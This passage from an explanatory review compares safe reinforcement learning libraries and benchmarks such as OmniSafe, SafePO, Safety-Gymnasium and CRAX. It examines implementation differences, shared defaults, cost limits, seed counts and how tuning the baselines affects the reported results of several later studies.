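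Even the three stronger PPO implementations differed significantly on nine games. On Atlantis, average scores were about 881,000 for Stable-Baselines3, 946,000 for CleanRL and 2,088,000 for Baselines. Baselines used an older version of the game software that allowed longer episodes by default. When the researchers gave it the same cap of 108,000 frames per episode, its score fell to about 848,000 and the significant difference disappeared. The same correction removed the differences on two other games but left six unexplained.

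Such differences can change a paper's conclusions. A 2017 study recommended the best settings for another algorithm, DDPG. When Hundal and colleagues repeated three of the study's experiments with a different library's implementation of DDPG, two of the three conclusions no longer held. They also identified 23 papers that had treated implementations as interchangeable.

Fairer comparison is a strong argument for a common codebase. If a researcher runs PPO-Lag and CPO in OmniSafe, both use the same wrappers and data collection, so one cannot have a different cap on episode length without the researcher noticing. The comparison can still be unfair if one algorithm has better settings than the other, but the researcher can inspect and report those settings far more easily than hidden differences between two libraries.

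The study also suggests that ordinary software testing has limits. Tianshou had 91% test coverage in the OmniSafe team's 2023 comparison, yet its PPO was among the weak performers. Tianshou's developers traced the problem to a misleading code example in their repository. Unit tests check components one at a time, so they can pass even when a user combines working components badly.

### When everyone shares the same mistake

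A common library creates the opposite danger, because an error or a poor default can reach every paper that relies on it. For example, Hundal and colleagues found an inconsistency in RLlib's version of SAC, a popular off-policy algorithm. RLlib's developers acknowledged the report, but the fault was still in the current release a year after the discovery. Anyone who used that version as a baseline may have beaten a weaker algorithm than they thought, and if several papers did so, their agreement would have looked like replication.

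Defaults carry a similar risk in OmniSafe, even when the code is correct. In the preprint's test of PPO-Lag on the Ant speed task, batch size (the number of samples the learner processes at a time) had a significant effect, and 128 worked best out of 64, 128 and 256. The four-line program above takes its batch size from the preset file, so researchers who never tune it would all inherit the same advantage or handicap. A carefully tuned new algorithm would then look better than it should against untuned PPO-Lag.

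Hundal and colleagues recommend that library developers routinely run the same algorithm in several libraries and investigate any disagreement, a technique called differential testing. The existence of both OmniSafe and SafePO makes this possible for safe reinforcement learning. On PointGoal1, their published averages for unsafe steps per episode were:

| Algorithm | SafePO | OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|
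| PPO | 48.2 | 55.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 37.6 | 25.8 |
| TRPO-Lag | 22.9 | 23.0 |
| CPO | 27.4 | 28.8 |
| PCPO | 20.5 | 23.0 |

TRPO-Lag's results are almost identical in the two libraries, including its share of PPO's reward, which was 72% in SafePO and 73% in OmniSafe. CPO and PCPO are close too. PPO-Lag shows the largest gap and is the first place for a developer to look, although OmniSafe's figure has a spread of plus or minus 35, so the gap could be chance. The agreement is encouraging but not independent confirmation, since many of the same people wrote both libraries and could have made the same mistake in each.

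## How later studies used and tested the tools

Researchers outside the Peking team have since used both tools, which tests them better than the team's own comparisons could. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) offer a faster alternative to Safety-Gymnasium but still call it the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning in continuous control. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) chose OmniSafe as their reference library because of its breadth and active development. Such remarks, citation counts and GitHub stars show that people know about a tool, but one has to look at individual studies to learn how many people ran it, with what settings, and whether they could reproduce a published result.

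### A cost limit of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the cost limit to zero because the usual limit of 25 makes little sense if a single collision could injure somebody. They used seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks: five level 2 navigation tasks and two tasks with speed limits. They ran ten existing algorithms in SafePO with its default settings, changing only the limit, and trained each for 20 million steps with five seeds. Their appendix gives the command for repeating a run, which takes only the algorithm, task, seed and limit.

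A cost limit of zero causes problems for the older algorithms. Cost is never negative, so a Lagrangian multiplier can rise but never fall. CPO ignores reward whenever it cannot find a nearby policy within the limit, and with a limit of zero it can do so for much of training.

SB-TRPO, the new algorithm, requires each update to achieve only part of the possible cost reduction, 75% in the main experiments. It computes one step that raises reward as fast as possible and another that lowers cost as fast as possible, then mixes them. Suppose the cost step would lower predicted cost by 2 and the reward step would raise predicted cost by 1. The update has to lower cost by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so the algorithm mixes five parts of the cost step with one part of the reward step, which lowers predicted cost by (5 × 2 − 1 × 1) / 6 = 1.5.

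Wagner and colleagues also changed the scoring. They report the share of episodes with no violation at all, and a "safe reward" that counts every episode with a violation as zero. These are some of the results for the Point robot on level 2 of Goal:

| Algorithm | Safe reward | Average cost | Episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lag | 1.3 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.09 | 17 | 79% |
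| CPO | −1.3 | 9.3 | 86% |

CPO was the safest of the four but made no progress on the task. SB-TRPO balanced safety and progress better, although about a third of its episodes still had a violation. Its average cost of 18 would have met the usual limit of 25, but the episodes with violations must have averaged about 56.

The comparison somewhat favours SB-TRPO because the researchers tried several values of its one new setting but left the baselines at defaults that the Peking team had used with a limit of 25. They also reran four baselines with a limit of 15. On the Goal task above, the safe reward of RCPO, one of the Lagrangian methods, rose from about zero to 1.0, with 71% of episodes free of violations. That is close to SB-TRPO's result, so part of the gap came from the limit rather than the algorithm. On the swimmer's speed task, however, RCPO's share of violation-free episodes fell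 from 67% to zero under the looser limit.

The main version of SB-TRPO also differs from the baselines in not using critics, the networks that predict future reward and cost. With critics and the same 75% setting, its safe reward on the swimmer task fell from 48 to 0.67, so the new update rule is not the only reason for its lead there.

### OmniSafe on other tasks

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used OmniSafe with different tasks. They compared their method with four off-policy baselines: SAC and DDPG, each with either an ordinary or a PID-controlled multiplier. The seven tasks are standard control problems with their own safety rules. For example, the Ant has to keep its body more than 0.25 metres above the ground.

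They also changed the formal problem. Instead of average cost, they limit the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe state during an episode. Their algorithm learns a barrier function, which gives every state a number that is low at the start and high wherever the robot is unsafe. If the number starts at η or less, is at least ν in every unsafe state and rises by at most c per step on average, then over T steps:

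probability of entering an unsafe state ≤ (η + c × T) / ν

With η = 0.1, ν = 1, c = 0.0002 and 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.3. When the robot enters an unsafe state during training, the algorithm fits a simple model to recent movements and uses that model to find the closest action that should lead back to safety.

The method did best on some of the more complex robots. On the Ant, it earned a reward of 5,820 with zero cost, while the best baseline earned 1,404 with a cost of 50. SAC-Lag almost matched it on the humanoid. On the pendulum, three of the four baselines beat it on both reward and cost.

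These results provide less evidence about safe exploration, the method's stated purpose. The Ant entered unsafe states 105,113 times in 600,000 training steps. Majumdar and colleagues give no such count for the baselines because, they argue, the baselines' formulation does not include a permitted probability of violation. But one can count unsafe steps for any algorithm, as Ray and colleagues did with their cost rate. The paper also omits the number of seeds and the cost limit, so a reader with the same version of OmniSafe would have to guess these settings to repeat the baseline runs.

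Ramanujam and colleagues applied OmniSafe outside robotics. They added a wrapper of fewer than 50 lines and ran eight of its algorithms on industrial problems such as scheduling power generators and managing a supply chain. An optimisation solver can find the best achievable reward for these problems, which gives a fixed standard that Safety-Gymnasium's tasks lack. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists OmniSafe among the libraries compatible with its tasks, in which simulated robot hands play the piano under limits such as those on power and collision forces.

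### Tighter limits and a failed run

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) used both tools in *SGPC*. They chose eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, five with speed limits and three navigation tasks at level 1. They added their method to OmniSafe's SAC-Lag and to its TD3-Lag, which applies the same multiplier to TD3, another off-policy algorithm. They kept all other settings the same, so removing their method restores the baseline.

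SGPC is meant to reduce the oscillation of Lagrangian methods. During training, it takes the policy's action in a stored state and tries a set of small random changes to it. It picks the change that best combines small size with low predicted cost. If a change helps, a second multiplier pulls the policy towards it. This multiplier never falls, so it takes effect at once if the policy becomes unsafe again.

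With five seeds, both versions of SGPC kept average cost below 25 on all eight tasks. Liu and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with limits of 15 and 5, and both versions met those limits too. None of the five off-policy baselines met the limit of 5 on all four tasks, and TD3-Lag's hopper had an average cost of 390.

The researchers also treat a lower cost as better when both methods are within the limit. Among the methods that stayed within the limit of 25, SGPC earned the highest reward on four tasks, all with speed limits. Existing methods did so on the hopper and on all three navigation tasks. In PointGoal1, for instance, CVPO, an off-policy method from another library, earned a reward of 26.8 at a cost of 24.9, and the SAC version of SGPC earned 25.6 at a cost of 12.6.

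SAC-Lag scored lower on that task, with a reward of 20.6 and a standard deviation of 10.3. Four runs near 25 and one near zero would produce almost exactly those figures, so a single failed run probably explains the gap. SGPC's reward is also about 20, with a standard deviation of about 10, when it tries 16, 256 or 1,024 candidate actions instead of its default of 64 for this task. Its advantage in reward over SAC-Lag may therefore depend on whether one run in five happened to fail.

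### Which results can be compared

| | Wagner and colleagues | Majumdar and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 7 from Safety-Gymnasium | 7 of their own | 8 from Safety-Gymnasium |
| Cost limit | 0, with a check at 15 | Not stated | 25, with 15 and 5 on four tasks |
| Seeds | 5 | Not stated | 5 |
| Training steps | 20 million | 50,000 to 1 million | 1 or 3 million |
| Baseline code | SafePO | OmniSafe | OmniSafe, plus FSRL for CVPO |

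Within each study, the algorithms ran on the same tasks, so readers can compare their results as far as the seeds and settings allow. Results from different studies are mostly not comparable. For example, all three studies include the one-legged hopper, on which the new methods got rewards of 860 (SB-TRPO), 3,204 (the kernel method) and 1,121 (the SAC version of SGPC). The kernel method's hopper has to keep its height and a joint angle within limits but has no speed limit, so it can get a much higher reward.

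The other two studies use the same hopper task and share two baselines, CPO and CUP, but their results differ. CPO scored 880 at zero cost in SafePO, with a cost limit of 0 and 20 million steps. In OmniSafe, it scored 1,105 at a cost of 61, with a cost limit of 25 and 1 million steps. Because the limits and step counts also differ, it is impossible to tell from these results how much of the gap comes from the library.

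The closest match is between the CPO runs on PointGoal1 by Liu and colleagues and those in the OmniSafe preprint, which share a library, a task name and a cost limit of 25. Average cost was 19.4 after 3 million steps in the runs by Liu and colleagues, and 28.8 after 10 million in the preprint. Even tasks with the same name can differ in what the robot observes. Liu and colleagues give the robot 90 distance readings for each kind of object, whereas the Point robot's entire observation in the Goal task of Wagner and colleagues is 60 numbers.

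### A faster rival and an outside check

Long simulations are one reason researchers run so few seeds. CRAX, a benchmark from Tomilin and colleagues, runs both the simulator and the learning algorithm on a graphics processor. Several of its tasks are modelled on Safety-Gymnasium's. On three shared tasks, its peak speed was between 340,000 and about a million steps per second, 25 to 180 times higher than Safety-Gymnasium's. The researchers estimate that their full set of experiments took two weeks and would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

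The team has a rival tool to promote, and the test conditions favoured it. The speed figures come from running thousands of simulations in parallel on an Nvidia H100, an expensive data-centre processor. Safety-Gymnasium was faster when only a few ran at once. The team also made the inherited navigation tasks harder, and warns that scores on them cannot be compared with published ones.

The Ant speed task is the exception, since both packages use the same robot and speed threshold. The team trained OmniSafe's PPO-Lag on the Safety-Gymnasium version and its own PPO-Lag on the CRAX version, using ten seeds and 2 million steps for each. Both reached a reward near 3,000, with cost fluctuating around the limit of 25. This took about 1 million steps with CRAX and about 1.9 million with OmniSafe. The researchers attributed the difference to contact physics and to differences between the two PPO programs.

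This is independent confirmation, which the agreement between SafePO and OmniSafe could not provide, but it covers only one algorithm on one task. The test is also fairly easy, because the speed limit caps reward and quite different algorithms reach similar rewards. OmniSafe's PPO with Sauté also earned nearly 3,000 on this task, and the SAC version of SGPC earned 2,886. Agreement on a navigation task would be stronger evidence.

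CRAX also supports one of the Peking team's findings with new code and partly new tasks. On every task where either algorithm exceeded the limit during training, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier exceeded it by less than PPO-Lag did.

### Seeds and ordinary settings

Tomilin and colleagues used the extra speed to measure how far results depend on the number of seeds. They trained eight algorithms, including ordinary PPO, with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight CRAX tasks. They then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the final reward and cost with different numbers of seeds. Averaged over tasks and algorithms, the interval extended this far on either side of the mean:

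| Seeds | Half-width of the interval, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

If two algorithms earn average rewards of 30 and 40 over three seeds each, a half-width of 40% gives intervals of 18 to 42 and 24 to 56. These overlap so much that the ranking is weak evidence of which algorithm is better. Similarly, an average cost of 25 would have an interval from 15 to 35, so three seeds would not show whether the policy meets a limit of 25. OpenAI's 2019 ranking and Safety-Gymnasium's comparison of SafePO with older code both use three seeds. The large differences they report may well be real, but their results are not reliable for judging whether a policy with a cost near the limit meets it.

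A narrow interval can also be misleading. On two tasks, Point Push and a reaching task for a robot arm, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

These percentages come from CRAX's own tasks and from runs of 500 million steps, so they do not apply directly to Safety-Gymnasium. They also vary widely between tasks. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and about 30% on Point Push. Three seeds may be enough for a task like Point Goal but far too few for one like Point Push, and researchers cannot tell which kind they have until they run more.

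Ordinary settings can matter even more than seeds. PPO has a clip setting that discourages large changes to an action's probability in one update, roughly those beyond 30% at a value of 0.3 and beyond 10% at 0.1. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lag's reward on Point Push from 25 to 81, with cost still at the limit. FOCOPS, which does not use this setting, earned 50 in the same experiments. In the main results, which used 0.3 and ten seeds, FOCOPS led PPO-Lag by 64 to 27. That lead may not mean FOCOPS handles the constraint better, since changing a setting unrelated to safety was enough to put PPO-Lag ahead.

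The experiments on settings used only three seeds, but chance is an unlikely explanation because two other PPO-based methods improved to about the same level. The result doesn't prove that PPO-Lag is better, since FOCOPS reached 71 when the team changed one of FOCOPS's settings and trained it for longer. The problem may also be smaller in the Peking team's libraries. Wagner and colleagues list 0.2 as the default clip value for SafePO's PPO-Lag, and CRAX's version already reached 75 at that value.

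Running the poorly tuned algorithm with more seeds would not have exposed the problem, only measured its performance more precisely. Researchers have to tune the baselines as carefully as the new method, using the tasks and cost limit they intend to report.
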